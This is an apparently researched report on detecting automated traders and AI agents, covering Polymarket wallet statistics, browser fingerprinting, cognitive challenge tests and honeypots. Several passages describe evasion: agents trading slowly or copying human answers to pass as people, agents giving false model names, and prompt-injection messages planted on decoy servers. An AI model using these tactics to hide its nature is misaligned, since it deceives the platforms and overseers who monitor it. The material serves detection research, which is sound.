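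Only 12,685 wallets, about 1 in 200, met the test. Their share of Polymarket depends heavily on what one counts.

| Share belonging to machine-run wallets | All their activity | Only months in which they met the test |
|---|---|---|
| Wallets | 0.5% | |
| Trades | 63.1% | 56.5% |
| Money traded | 28.3% | 23.9% |
| Fees paid | 36.6% | 32.5% |

These wallets made 63 per cent of trades on Polymarket but moved less than 30 per cent of the money, because their average trade was only about a quarter the size of everyone else's. A headline saying that "bots are 63 per cent of Polymarket" would greatly overstate their share of the money, and their share of wallets even more.

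A trader needs to know the chance that the counterparty is a machine, and none of these figures measures that exactly. In August, machine-run wallets accounted for 30.8 per cent of the money traded, and trades with at least one such wallet made up 48.6 per cent. Assuming that the first figure counts both sides of each trade, these wallets traded with each other for 13 per cent of the money (2 × 30.8 − 48.6) and with other wallets for about 36 per cent. So for every $100 that the other wallets traded, about $26 was against a machine-run wallet.

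The rule probably flags few human traders, but a wallet can meet it without trading continuously. Three quick orders every hour for one day would be enough if the wallet kept a similar rhythm for the rest of the month. Two partners on opposite sides of the world could do this by hand. Bitquery acknowledges that some of the wallets may belong to teams, and it had no known human accounts to test the rule on.

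Short gaps between orders would be a much worse test on their own. More than 29,000 wallets typically had gaps of less than five seconds, but at least 16,000 of them failed the round-the-clock condition. Some of those that failed may belong to bots that stop at night, and others to people who placed a few quick orders once and never came back.

A person can place a large order before going to bed, and other traders may fill it piece by piece all night. Bitquery therefore counted only each order's first trade as activity. If it had counted every partial trade, 17,329 wallets would have met the test, and their share of the money would have been 44.1 per cent instead of 28.3 per cent.

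Neither usernames nor profits were useful for identifying bots. Of the machine-run wallets, 77 per cent had a username that somebody had chosen, compared with 67 per cent of all wallets, even though bots might be expected to skip the website. Over nine days in August, 34 per cent of machine-run wallets made money after fees, compared with 38 per cent of the others.

Machine-run wallets had 55 per cent of the money in the last 15 minutes before a bet was settled, but only 16 per cent when more than a week remained. Bots may well prefer fast markets, but part of the difference could come from the rule used to identify them. The rule detects fast bots, so it would miss a program that reads the news and adjusts its election bets twice a day.

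### What the public record leaves out

The concentration of money in a few wallets is another poor indicator of automation. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that the top 1 per cent of Polymarket wallets account for 79.2 per cent of the money. Rich people and large firms could produce this concentration without bots, and one trader may own several of those wallets.

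*Fill-Side Behavioral Concentration on Polymarket* (Nechepurenko, 2026) examines how much a researcher can learn from the public record. It partly corrects an earlier version, which described its data as covering the full week of 21–27 April 2026. The data actually ran from the evening of Saturday 25 April to the end of Monday 27 April, or 2.285 days. That period is too short to establish anyone's habits and contains only one working day.

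The study's method of counting trades also distorted its results. When one order matches several waiting orders, Polymarket's exchange writes a record for each waiting order and another that summarises the whole trade. The study credited every record to both parties. If a single waiting order fills a $1,000 bet, the bettor gets two records averaging $1,000, but if ten smaller orders fill it, the bettor gets eleven records averaging $182. The second bettor looks more active and more like a bot, even though each placed one bet with one click.

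By this count, the most active 12.6 per cent of addresses accounted for 81.4 per cent of the money. Nechepurenko warns that counting each match only once could change these shares. The data also excluded many bets with more than two possible outcomes.

A clustering program put all the addresses in one group at each of the fifteen settings Nechepurenko tried. Polymarket could still have more than one kind of trader, since people and bots may overlap on the features the study measured, or the counting rule may have blurred the boundary between them.

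Polymarket's blockchain records include completed trades but not cancelled orders. If one wallet places ten orders that all trade, and another places the same ten plus 10,000 that it cancels within a second, their public records will be identical. So nobody can tell from these records whether a wallet floods the market with orders it never means to fill, one of the clearest signs of fast automated trading.

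### How researchers classify high-frequency traders

Exchanges do see cancellations, and researchers with access to exchange data have for years used order flow to identify high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade very quickly and usually hold what they buy only briefly.

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2010) studied 6 May 2010, when American markets briefly became extremely volatile. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts that traded a popular share-index future into six categories according to how they traded, and classified sixteen as high-frequency traders. These sixteen made almost a third of the day's trades by volume but rarely held a net position of more than 3,000 contracts. The version later published by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues treats high-frequency traders as the most active intermediaries, who are traders that buy and sell throughout the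 day without an official duty to do so. The label is therefore based on an account's trading and doesn't show whether a person or a program was running it.

Goshima, Tobe and Uno (2019), in *Trader Classification by Cluster Analysis*, grouped traders by the share of their trades they kept as holdings, how often they sent orders, how often they cancelled them, and how many stocks they handled on each server. A human trader is particularly unlikely to match the last feature by chance. Firms assign only a few stocks to a server to save tiny fractions of a second, which would not help someone trading with a mouse.

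Different definitions of high-frequency trading can give very different totals. *High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets* (ESMA, 2014) covers 100 stocks in nine countries in May 2013. ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, wrote in the abstract that no method captures high-frequency trading exactly, so it gave a lower and an upper estimate. The lower one counts firms whose main business is high-frequency trading. The upper one uses speed, and according to Markets Media, ESMA looked at whether the fastest 10 per cent of a firm's order changes and cancellations in a stock took less than 100 milliseconds.

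The law firm CMS (2014) gives the resulting range as 24 to 43 per cent of the value traded. WatersTechnology's *HFT May Account for Three Quarters of European Equity Orders* explains that the first method misses investment banks, which may trade at high frequency in one stock but not in another. So the regulator could not settle on one number, even with the firms' names and 456 million order messages.

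Without such data, researchers can estimate how much high-frequency trading occurs but can't identify who does it. In *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading*, Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues (2026) used Nasdaq records from 2009 that show whether each party to a trade was a high-frequency trader. They trained a model to predict those traders' share of each stock's daily volume from 24 public measures, such as trading volume and the gap between the best bid and offer. Because the model estimates only this daily share, it can't show which accounts belong to high-frequency traders.

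Their checks were unusually good. They trained the model on the first half of 2009 and tested it on the second. They also checked whether its estimates changed after events that should have affected the amount of fast trading. The estimates rose after Nasdaq sped up its data feed in 2011 and fell after an American exchange introduced a deliberate delay in 2017. A similar model trained on Paris data from 2009 worked as well in 2017 as it had in 2010. A broker that doesn't know which of its accounts are automated could use the same kind of event test, by making automated trading harder and seeing whether its detector flags fewer accounts.

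### Why finding automation doesn't find AI

All of these methods look for signs that software is placing the orders, such as speed, regularity and trading around the clock. A language model and a ten-line script can both produce these signs. The accounts in the Ethereum and Solana studies were also labelled only "human" or "bot", so the classifiers could not learn to distinguish AI agents from other bots.

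Even with labels for AI agents, the records might contain little to learn from. Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined open-source bot software, including a toolkit that lets AI agents swap tokens on Solana. The agent's reasoning happens off the blockchain, which records only the resulting transaction. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) similarly notes that giving an AI agent its own wallet lets it trade without a person approving each transaction, but that any program with a wallet can be automated this way.

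An AI agent may look less like a bot than a simple script does. A language model often takes several seconds to decide on a trade, and an agent that responds to news will trade at irregular times. A script that buys every Monday at 9 a.m. is much easier to notice. Definitions of high-frequency trading are even less suited to finding such an agent. FIA (2015), a futures industry association, described a proposed European threshold of two messages a second, or 75,000 a day, which is far above the activity of an agent that sends ten orders a day.

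As more honest users adopt agents, automation will also become weaker evidence of wrongdoing. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, studied x402, a system that AI agents use to pay for data and computing. They wanted to separate real purchases from payments that operators made to themselves to inflate the numbers. Detectors of fake trading usually look for high volume, regular timing and identical amounts, but an honest agent that pays a tenth of a cent per request produces all three patterns.

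Ling and colleagues therefore traced where payments went. Of 136.7 million payments on one blockchain, 21 per cent went from a wallet to itself or around a closed loop, and another 64 per cent stayed within a group of linked wallets. This method can reveal an operator paying itself, but it can't show whether an AI made the payment. It also does not prove that the linked wallets belong to one operator, since a company that holds money for many customers' agents can produce the same pattern.

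An agent can also avoid detection by trading slowly. For example, it might check the market at 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. and place one order each time, after a random delay of a few minutes. Its longest daily gap would be about 15 hours, long enough to pass for sleep. Its trades would fall in two hours of the day, giving an entropy of 1, far below that of a busy bot. It would make about 60 trades a month, pay ordinary fees and have few failures. Every timing feature in these studies would suggest a human trader.

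Some operators already disguise faster bots. Zheng and colleagues found 21 open-source projects for faking trading volume. Software of this kind can randomise the times and sizes of trades and spread them over many addresses. Bitquery's rule is even easier to escape. It requires orders in all 24 hours of a day, so a bot that stops between 3 and 4 a.m. every night will never meet it.

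## Detecting agents from how they use a website

An agent that places one order at 9 a.m. and another at 6 p.m. can look like a person in the trading records. If it trades through a broker's website, though, it has to connect to the site, load a page, fill in an order form and press a button. The broker can record these steps, but the counterparty can't see them.

When an agent opens a broker's website to buy ten Ford shares, the broker first receives an IP address, a number that shows which network the visitor is using, such as a home internet provider or a data centre. The browser and the website then set up encryption using a protocol called TLS. The browser starts by sending a list of the encryption methods it supports, which depends on the browser software. Next, the browser requests the page and adds headers, short lines of text that give details such as its name, version and preferred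 language. Once the page has loaded, a script can read further properties, including the screen size, the fonts and the number of processor cores. It can also record typing, scrolling and pointer movement.

Researchers combine these traits into a fingerprint, a set that recurs often enough to identify a kind of software, a model or an operator.

### Three experiments with browsing agents

For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website where visitors booked a flight, shopped and replied to a forum post. They recorded 1,000 sessions from each of seven AI agents that operate a web browser, and 546 sessions from 56 students. They trained a classifier on 80 per cent of the sessions to identify each visitor as human or as one of the seven agents, then tested it on the rest.

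Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, sent six agents through seven test pages 30 times each and asked 30 people to go through them once. They also ran three crawlers, programs that follow links and copy pages. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, collected 1,383 visits made by six agents, six older automation tools and the researchers themselves.

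All three studies report F1, which combines sensitivity (*S*) with precision (*P*), the share of a detector's labels that are right. F1 is 2*PS*/(*P* + *S*). It runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if sensitivity and precision are both high.

| | Wang and colleagues | Kang and colleagues | Fayolle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Human visitors | 56 students on their own computers | 30 people on one laptop | The researchers on two laptops |
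| F1 from IP address | | | 0.54 |
| F1 from TLS | | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| F1 from headers | | 0.79 | |
| F1 from timing of page requests | | 0.85 | |
| F1 from browser properties | 0.82 | | 0.93 |
| F1 from typing, scrolling and pointer | 0.999 | 1.00 | |
| F1 from all of the study's evidence | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

These scores measure how well a classifier identified the exact visitor, which is harder than telling people from machines. A classifier that mistook one agent for another would score lower even if it never mistook an agent for a person.

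### What each layer can separate

An IP address identifies a network, so an agent on the customer's laptop has the same address as the customer. In the experiment by Fayolle and colleagues, agents on the researchers' laptops shared the researchers' addresses. Agents that run on a company's servers can be easier to spot. ChatGPT Agent usually had a data-centre address, but Browser Use and Skyvern nearly always appeared to connect from ordinary homes.

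A TLS fingerprint identifies the software that makes the connection, regardless of who controls it. An agent that operates the customer's own copy of Chrome therefore tends to have the same fingerprint as the customer. Different agents can also look alike. Kang and colleagues found that Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT had almost identical network traits, and their classifier never correctly identified Gemini from TLS or headers alone. The headers were still unusual, because all three agents always reported a version of Chrome that runs without a visible window.

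Browser properties mostly describe the computer. When Wang and colleagues ran three agents on the same Mac, all three had the same browser fingerprint, which is the main reason browser properties scored only 0.82 in their study. But ChatGPT Agent reported an unusual combination to both Wang's team and Fayolle's, a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and 13 processor cores, and a broker could look for it.

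Contradictions between traits can also reveal an agent. ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported running on a Mac but pasted text with the Windows keyboard shortcut. Fayolle and colleagues found that the "stealth" settings in some products often made those products easier to detect, because the altered properties no longer matched the unaltered ones.

Behaviour separated the agents best. Three of the agents Wang and colleagues tested averaged between 1 and 10 milliseconds between keystrokes. Three others pasted their text, and Claude normally filled in a whole box at once. The students typed far more slowly and less evenly, and often pressed one key before releasing the previous one. They also moved their pointers across the page, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to the next thing to click.

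The perfect behaviour score that Kang and colleagues report depends partly on their test pages. Four of the six agents skipped the last task in every run, and the classifier's inputs included which pages a visitor had opened, so skipping the task could help identify them. A broker's customers don't follow a set list of pages, so a classifier on a broker's site could not use this clue.

Neither behaviour experiment included simple scripts that operate a browser. Wang and colleagues tested no fixed-rule bots, and the crawlers in the other study never ran the code that records behaviour. Like an agent, a short script can paste text and make the pointer jump. Skyvern controls its browser through Playwright, which programmers also use for ordinary scripts. A jumping pointer is therefore good evidence that software is operating the page, but weak evidence that an AI is making the decisions. Fayolle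 and colleagues did include scripted browsers and could tell them from agents, mainly by browser properties.

### Naming the model behind the agent

A broker may also want to know which model an agent uses, for example after learning that one model has a dangerous fault. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 14 models could be identified from what they did on Wikipedia and Amazon. All the models used the same harness, the software that turns a model's decisions into clicks and keystrokes. The average F1 was between 0.73 and 0.79 on four sets of tasks, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. The most useful clues were the lengths of the pauses between actions.

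The method worked much worse on websites and harnesses that were not in its training data. When the researchers trained the classifier on one website and tested it on the other, F1 fell to between 0.26 and 0.30. In a smaller test with six models, changing the harness reduced F1 to between 0.10 and 0.21, about as good as guessing. Training on both harnesses restored most of the accuracy, so a broker would need examples of each model with each common harness, collected on its own website.

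Even then, the result would only identify the software. Two customers who use the same product with the same model could have identical fingerprints, even if only one of their agents is following its instructions.

### An agent told to read like a person

Most agents in these experiments were only trying to finish a task. *Of Bots and Men*, a conference abstract by Link, Özüdoğru and colleagues at Utrecht University, tested an agent that was trying to look human. The experiment used a maze task, in which a participant reads a sentence one word at a time and chooses which of two words comes next.

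The researchers told the agent to imitate human reaction times and to answer about 95 per cent of the comprehension questions correctly. Its average speed and accuracy closely matched people's, but it slowed down more than people did at the end of a sentence. It also failed to slow down at a difficult point in the middle of some sentences, where people did.

The first detector was trained only on human data and flagged any unusual session. It caught every agent session, but its precision was 0.35, so nearly two-thirds of its flags were wrong. The researchers then added a second detector trained on data from both people and agents. Together, the two detectors caught every agent session and flagged no people.

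Next, the researchers told the agent to imitate people on every measure the detectors used. Sensitivity (which they call recall) fell to 0.9, still with no false flags. This suggests that the finer patterns of human reading were hard for the agent to copy. But the abstract doesn't give the number of people or agent sessions, so the margin of error is unknown. If there were only ten agent sessions, a sensitivity of 0.9 would mean the detector missed one.

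The poor precision of the first detector matters more for a broker, which can easily collect sessions from customers it knows are human but may have no examples of the agents it is looking for. A detector trained on people alone can only find unusual behaviour, and many customers who behave unusually are human.

The maze task also gives a detector more information than an ordinary trade does. Every participant reads the same sentences, so researchers know where a person should slow down. Customers on a trading website choose what to read, and may buy a share without reading anything.

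### Would it work on a trading platform?

The human samples are too small to establish a low false-positive rate. By the 3/*n* rule, a detector that flags none of 30 people could still wrongly flag up to 10 per cent of human customers. Wang and colleagues' test data contained about 109 human sessions. Even if each session came from a different person, a detector that flagged none of them could still have a false-positive rate of up to 2.8 per cent, or about 27,500 false flags per million human customers.

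Those sessions came from only 56 students, who each repeated every task. Wang and colleagues describe an ordinary 80–20 split of the data, which may have put sessions from the same student in both the training and the test data and so raised the score. The students also used their own computers, while the agents ran on a few laboratory machines and company servers, so browser properties may have separated the two groups partly because their equipment differed. In Kang and colleagues' study, all 30 people used one laptop, and the network classifier may have learned to recognise that laptop.

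The scores also depend on the task. When Wang and colleagues trained their classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, F1 from behaviour alone fell from 0.999 to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser properties raised it to between 0.93 and 0.97, but those properties came from the same computers in training and testing, so the improvement might be smaller on new customers' computers. A classifier trained on flight bookings may therefore not work well on a broker's order form.

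Trading sessions can also be very short. In the FP-Agent experiment, the classifier needed about three minutes of behaviour to reach its best score, or one minute if it could also use browser properties. Lugoloobi and colleagues' classifier needed about 100 recorded events, such as clicks and keystrokes, to approach its best score at identifying the model. After ten events, its F1 was 0.27. A customer who logs in, types "10" and presses "buy" might not produce many more than ten events. Customers using phones also have no mouse pointer to track.

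The largest differences between agents and people will probably carry over to trading sites. People don't type with 5 milliseconds between keys on any website, and an agent that pastes text into a forum may well paste it into an order form. A broker would still have to measure the detector's error rates on its own trading pages.

### People who look like agents

Some people use a website much as an agent would. A blind customer may move around a page using only the keyboard. Someone who can't type may dictate an order, so the text appears in the box all at once. Built In's *Is Your CAPTCHA Keeping Humans Out?* explains that a widely used Google bot test examines how the cursor moves, so people without a mouse or trackpad are more likely to be mistaken for bots.

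The test then gives disabled users a visual or audio puzzle that they may be unable to solve. *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021), from the web standards body W3C, says that such puzzles "fail to properly recognize users with disabilities as human". Smashing Magazine's *The Accessibility Problem With Authentication Methods Like CAPTCHA* (2025) argues that developers' attempts to block bots have made much of the web inaccessible to disabled people.

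A low average error rate can hide this problem. Suppose 10,000 of a broker's million human customers never use a pointer, and a detector wrongly flags half of them and nobody else. Its overall false-positive rate is 0.5 per cent, but for those customers it is 50 per cent. The broker should report a separate error rate for people who use assistive technology, such as screen readers and dictation software.

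The effect of a flag also depends on how the website responds. According to New Zealand Government guidance, a newer version of Google's test only gives a score, and the website's owner decides what to do about a low one. A broker that freezes an account because of a low score might stop a disabled customer from selling while prices are falling. A phone call would do less harm, if the customer can use a phone.

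### New releases and private data

An update can change an agent's fingerprint. Fayolle and colleagues saw several products change during their four-month study. Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent's browser properties varied during their experiment, probably because its developer had changed the system. Kang and colleagues did not test their classifier on new versions of the agents, and warn that its accuracy may decline as agents develop.

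Recognising that an agent is new is also difficult. Lugoloobi and colleagues left one model at a time out of the training data and tested whether the classifier could flag it as unfamiliar. The AUROC was above 0.6 for most models, only modestly better than guessing. For one model on one set of tasks it was 0.38, meaning the classifier tended to score that model as more familiar than the ones it was trained on. Retraining took about three seconds, but a broker would first have to notice the new agent and collect labelled sessions from it.

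Frequent retraining means collecting more data about all users, including humans. *Dazed & Confused* (2023) cites research showing that Google's bot test tracked cookies, browsing history, screen resolution and mouse activity. W3C welcomes tests without puzzles but warns that some of them expose a lot of personal data.

The same data can also identify individuals. Kang and colleagues cite a study of 150,000 people by Crichton and colleagues, in which browsing behaviour removed 78 to 85 per cent of a user's anonymity within 60 seconds. A broker already knows its customers' names, but these records could also show when a customer is ill or that someone else is using the account. The broker could reduce the risk by keeping only summary figures, such as the average time between keystrokes, and deleting the raw recordings.

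### Orders that never touch a web page

Many traders send orders through a programming interface (API) instead of the website. An API is a set of commands that lets a customer's software communicate directly with the broker's. To buy ten Ford shares, the software sends a short message with the share's symbol, the quantity and a key that identifies the account. No page loads, so the broker has no screen size, typing, scrolling or pointer movement to examine.

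The broker still receives an IP address, a TLS fingerprint, some headers and the time of each message. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, these data were enough to identify all three crawlers almost perfectly, because the crawlers' software connected so differently from a browser. But on a programming interface, every customer's software differs from a browser, so that difference would show only that the customer is using the interface as intended.

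The connection also doesn't show whether an AI wrote the order. OpenClaw, one of the agents that Fayolle and colleagues tested, sometimes fetched pages through an ordinary Python program instead of a browser. Those connections had the same TLS fingerprint as some connections made by cURL, a command-line tool with no AI in it.

Honest traders have used programming interfaces for years, and some brokers now invite customers to connect AI agents through them. As more agents connect this way, fewer will appear in a website detector's data, and those that do may not be typical. Some will belong to customers whose broker offers no other way to connect an agent, and others to people who would rather not tell the broker they have one.

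## Tests that ask the other party to respond

In a challenge test, a broker gives a trader a task or question chosen because humans and machines respond to it differently. A broker that only watches an account has to wait for the trader to do something revealing, and a trader that buys $200 of Ford stock every Monday may never do so.

Suppose people and agents place the Monday order in exactly the same way. The total variation distance (TV) between their orders is then 0, and no detector can use the orders to do better than a coin toss. Now suppose the broker shows each customer twelve digits for a few seconds and asks the customer to repeat them in order. If 5 per cent of people and 98 per cent of agents get all twelve right, TV is 0.93. With equal numbers of people and agents, the broker could classify 96.5 per cent of customers correctly from this one answer.

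These figures are invented, and they assume the agent does its best. An agent told to act human could hide its ability by getting a few digits wrong on purpose. Agents can't fake an ability they lack, so the original challenge tests used tasks that machines did badly.

### Tasks that machines do badly

A CAPTCHA, short for "completely automated public Turing test to tell computers and humans apart", gives a website's visitor a task that is easy for people and hard for programs, such as reading distorted letters or picking out the photographs that contain a traffic light. The test works only while programs can't do the task well.

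Searles and Tsudik (2023), in *Observing CAPTCHAS "in the Wild"*, described a contest of nearly two decades in which the puzzles became harder for both bots and people. The security expert Bruce Schneier titled his post on the research *Bots Are Better than Humans at Solving CAPTCHAs*. Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, found that agents using GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as people on two kinds of image puzzle.

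Some puzzles have resisted AI models for longer. *COGNITION* (2025) tested models on 18 kinds of CAPTCHA, and the best model solved about 60 per cent at the first attempt. When a puzzle required them to place a dot, models often described the right target but gave coordinates that the puzzle rejected. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) targets this weakness with interactive tasks that require the visitor to handle objects on the page. A broker that relied on such tasks would have to replace them whenever new models learned to do them.

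### Tasks that machines do too well

Language models can remember lists and do sums far better than most people, and new models are unlikely to lose that advantage. But an agent can pretend to be worse than it is, so a test of these skills has to distinguish real human mistakes from imitated ones.

In a serial recall task, a participant sees a list of items and then repeats them in order. People can hold only a few items in working memory. They tend to remember the beginning and end of the list best, and they often swap neighbouring items. An agent that tries to get a third of the list wrong may match a human score but make different mistakes, for example by spreading them evenly across the list.

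A mathematical model of working memory can help detect this. Such a model predicts how likely each mistake is, given a few settings, such as how many items a person can hold. The examiner finds the settings that best fit a participant's answers and checks whether the result looks human. Schug and Lake (2026), in *Are they human?*, used cognitive modelling of a serial recall task to tell online participants from language models. The method still worked when they told the language models to imitate the limits of human memory. But an operator could also use a memory model to fake human mistakes, with a short program choosing which items to forget and the agent typing the answer.

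Questions that tempt people into errors of judgement work similarly. In *Just Be Human*, Dgani, Geva and Goldstein (2026) used eleven short questions from research on cognitive biases. One asks how many different two-person committees a group of ten can form. A language model can easily calculate the answer, 45, while many people will guess. The classifier learns which combinations of answers are typical of people, rather than marking answers right or wrong.

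The researchers collected answers from 914 people and 12 language models. They also tested a system that Sean Westwood designed to impersonate people in surveys, which gives a model an invented age, income and political party, along with its earlier answers. They left out one of these thirteen AI systems at a time, trained the classifier without it, and then tested the classifier on it. The AUROC averaged 0.993 and was 0.983 for Westwood's system. With the threshold set to catch 95 per cent of machines, the classifier wrongly flagged 1.3 per cent of people. Using only three questions raised this to 1.9 per cent.

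That is a very good result for such a short test. If 1 per cent of a broker's customers were agents, about 42 per cent of those flagged by the eleven-question version would be agents. Dgani and colleagues had also made detection harder by removing the "I don't know" option and collecting the answers again, because 84 of Westwood's 200 invented people had chosen it at least once and none of the real people had.

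However, the questions are now public, and nobody had designed Westwood's system to beat this classifier. An operator could ask a few hundred people the same questions and have each agent copy all of one person's answers. No classifier could then tell the agent from a person by its answers alone. The broker would need a steady supply of new questions and would have to collect human answers to each one before using it.

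### How someone does the task

Roundtable's *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents* describes CogCAPTCHA30, a battery of 30 tasks that includes image puzzles that people and agents solved equally well. But people and agents differed in the order they clicked the pictures, how often they changed direction, and how many extra pictures they selected.

Most of the other tasks come from psychology laboratories, and each takes less than a minute. In one, a player repeatedly chooses a card from one of four decks with different risks and rewards. Two players may win the same amount even though one stays with a deck after a win and the other keeps switching.

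Rmus and colleagues recruited 100 people, kept the data from 97, and tested each of the three agents on the battery 50 times. On 13 of the 30 tasks, the agents' scores did not differ significantly from people's. For those tasks, classifiers that used only the score had an average AUROC of 0.55, which is close to chance, while classifiers that used measures of how the participant did the task averaged 0.88.

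One such task would not be enough for a broker, because an AUROC of 0.88 could mean catching only about 25 per cent of agents at a 1 per cent false-positive rate. Combining tasks should help. A classifier that used three together reached only 0.89, but detection was harder in that test because it also included five smaller models, some of which behaved more like people.

To test mimicry, the researchers trained open models to act human on three tasks, instead of just telling them to. Some models learned to copy people's individual choices. Others also learned to match people's averages on the measures the classifier used, such as how often a player repeats a winning choice. The table shows how often the classifier mistook each model for a person. Centaur is a model that other researchers trained on over 10 million human choices in psychology experiments.

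| Model | Original measures | New measures, same task | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0–8% | | |
| Centaur | 44% | 43% | |
| Trained to copy people's choices | 42% | 34% | 17% |
| Trained to match the classifier's measures | 66% | 39% | 20% |

The last two rows are averages over five model sizes. The most successful model passed as human 90.5 per cent of the time on the original measures, but only 18 per cent of the time on a new task. A broker that used such a battery should therefore keep its measures secret and change its tasks often. These results need confirmation from researchers with no stake in them, since three of the paper's four authors work for Roundtable, which is developing a human-verification product.

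Some agents may be detectable because they fail to finish a task. In *CogArena*, Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had four models take ten behavioural experiments through a web browser, ten times each. Many sessions were never completed. The completed ones reproduced some typical human patterns reliably and others not at all. An unfinished task is only weak evidence of an agent, though, because people also abandon tedious tasks.

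### Instructions that a person would ignore

Attackers can hijack AI agents by planting instructions for them to follow, a technique known as prompt injection. The same technique can help reveal whether a trader is an AI agent. A language model may follow the planted instruction, while a simple script can't interpret it and a person usually has no reason to follow it.

Reworr and Volkov (2025), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, were among the first to detect agents by planting instructions for them. A honeypot is a decoy computer that records what attackers do, and similar decoys might attract rogue agents. Theirs was a deliberately vulnerable server at ten internet addresses. Its welcome message addressed any language model that read it and told it to return a made-up command, "cat8193". Another message said that the command needed a key, the name of the first US president. An attacker who typed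 "Washington" was then asked for a poem about its original purpose and goals, which might reveal its operator's instructions.

A curious person could also answer, so Reworr and Volkov measured response times. Their own test agents, which used GPT-4o, typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while human testers needed several seconds to read the message and type. Most ordinary bots were as fast as the agents. Reworr and Volkov therefore counted an attacker as a confirmed AI agent only if it both followed the instruction and responded quickly.

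In about three months, the server recorded 8,130,731 attempted attacks. Only eight attackers followed a planted instruction and were counted as potential AI agents. The paper describes one that passed both tests, with a median response time of 1.7 seconds. Another often took more than 10 seconds between commands and was probably a person who had gone along with the instruction.

The experiment can't show how many agents attacked the server, because an agent that ignored the instructions would look like any other bot. The time limit is also out of date, since a newer agent may reason for many seconds before acting. A trading agent that places two orders a day could easily wait a minute before answering.

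### Why newer agents resist, and what they still reveal

Developers now train models to distrust planted commands. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) planted a message on a decoy server telling attacking agents to report which model they used. In 30 attacks with five different models, no agent gave its true model. In all 21 attacks where the researchers analysed the agents' reactions, the agent recognised the message as a prompt injection, and in 12 it also called the server a trap because of the message.

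The researchers did much better when they made the question part of the agent's task. In another version, an agent seeking the server's passwords first had to submit a connection request with a compulsory field for its model's name. Agents gave the true name in 14 of 15 attacks. A compulsory field looks more like routine paperwork, and less like an attack, than a message telling a language model to stop and identify itself.

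The main experiment used 15 models. Agents often gave a false name, usually that of a retired model, so the server rejected common false names and asked again. It also required written notes, such as a plan for undoing a change, and a classifier compared their wording with samples from known models. The researchers used the declared name if it was valid and the classifier's result if it was not. This identified the right model in 90 to 92 per cent of attacks. The classifier alone identified the right model in 36 to 54 per cent, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing.

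In one test to identify the harness, the software around the model, the server left a request unanswered for 150 seconds. Some harnesses stop a slow command after a fixed time, while others leave it running and let the model do something else. In 92 per cent of attacks, this test and similar ones together correctly identified which of four harnesses was in use.

Pasquini and colleagues then told six models to give a false name. The declared name was right in only 8 per cent of attacks, down from 95 per cent, but the accuracy of identifying models from their writing fell only from 81 to 77 per cent. The writing scores were higher in this test than in the main experiment partly because the classifier already had samples from every model, harness and task. The agents also had no instructions to disguise their style.

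Every attacker in these experiments was an AI agent, so the results show how well the method tells one agent from another, but not how often it would mistake a person or a simple script for an agent.

### What a market allows

Traders on an anonymous order book can't send each other questions or planted instructions. Someone negotiating with a dealer by chat could try either, but a busy human dealer might reasonably refuse to respond.

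The closest equivalent on an exchange is a probing order, a small order sent to see how others react. Suppose a trader bids for a single share at one cent above the best bid, and another bid tops it 5 milliseconds later. Software almost certainly placed the second bid, but that software could be a simple script rather than an AI agent. The trader also can't see whose bid it was.

Subtler differences would take many more probes to detect. Suppose people change their orders after 10 per cent of probes and AI agents after 12 per cent. Even a trader who could tell which account was reacting would need about 1,900 probes to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. An exchange wouldn't need to send probes, because it can study how traders react to the small orders that arrive all day.

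Probing can also be illegal. American futures law, for example, bans spoofing, which is placing an order while intending to cancel it before it trades. A probe is legally safer if its sender is willing to trade at the stated price, though thousands of such probes could still mislead others about demand. Publishing a false news story to see which accounts react like a known model would be worse, because other investors could lose money.

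A venue has more freedom on its own website, where it can set a challenge at login or before accepting an order. It could also hide an instruction on the page, but the instruction would have to be harmless, because a customer's authorised agent might obey it. A blind customer might also hear it from a screen reader and reasonably follow it. None of these tests work for customers who connect through a programming interface, where the venue expects software.

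Challenges are also unfair to some customers. According to UNU's *CAPTCHAs losing ground to AI*, up to half of users give up on audio CAPTCHAs, which take an average of 28.4 seconds to solve, compared with 9.8 seconds for visual ones. In tests of memory and judgement, a statistician who answers every question correctly may look like a machine. Dgani and colleagues recruited only people aged 18 to 69 whose first language was English, so their false-positive rate may not apply to older customers or to those who trade in a second language. A memory test could also reveal early signs of dementia, medical information that a broker may have no right to collect.

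### Passing the test and handing over the session

A customer can pass any of these tests and let an agent take over a minute later. This is a relay, in which one party answers the challenge and another does the trading. The broker is right that a person responded, but that person isn't making the trading decisions. Even lasting proof that the account belongs to a real human wouldn't show who makes them. An agent can also start a relay and might pay a person to solve a puzzle it can't solve itself.

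A customer can also get an AI's help without giving it control of the session. *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (2026), which reports an online experiment with an economic game, credits a comprehension test with keeping bots out. It warns that participants who ask a chatbot for advice on a second device are much harder to detect. A broker's challenge would not detect such a customer, who would pass it personally.

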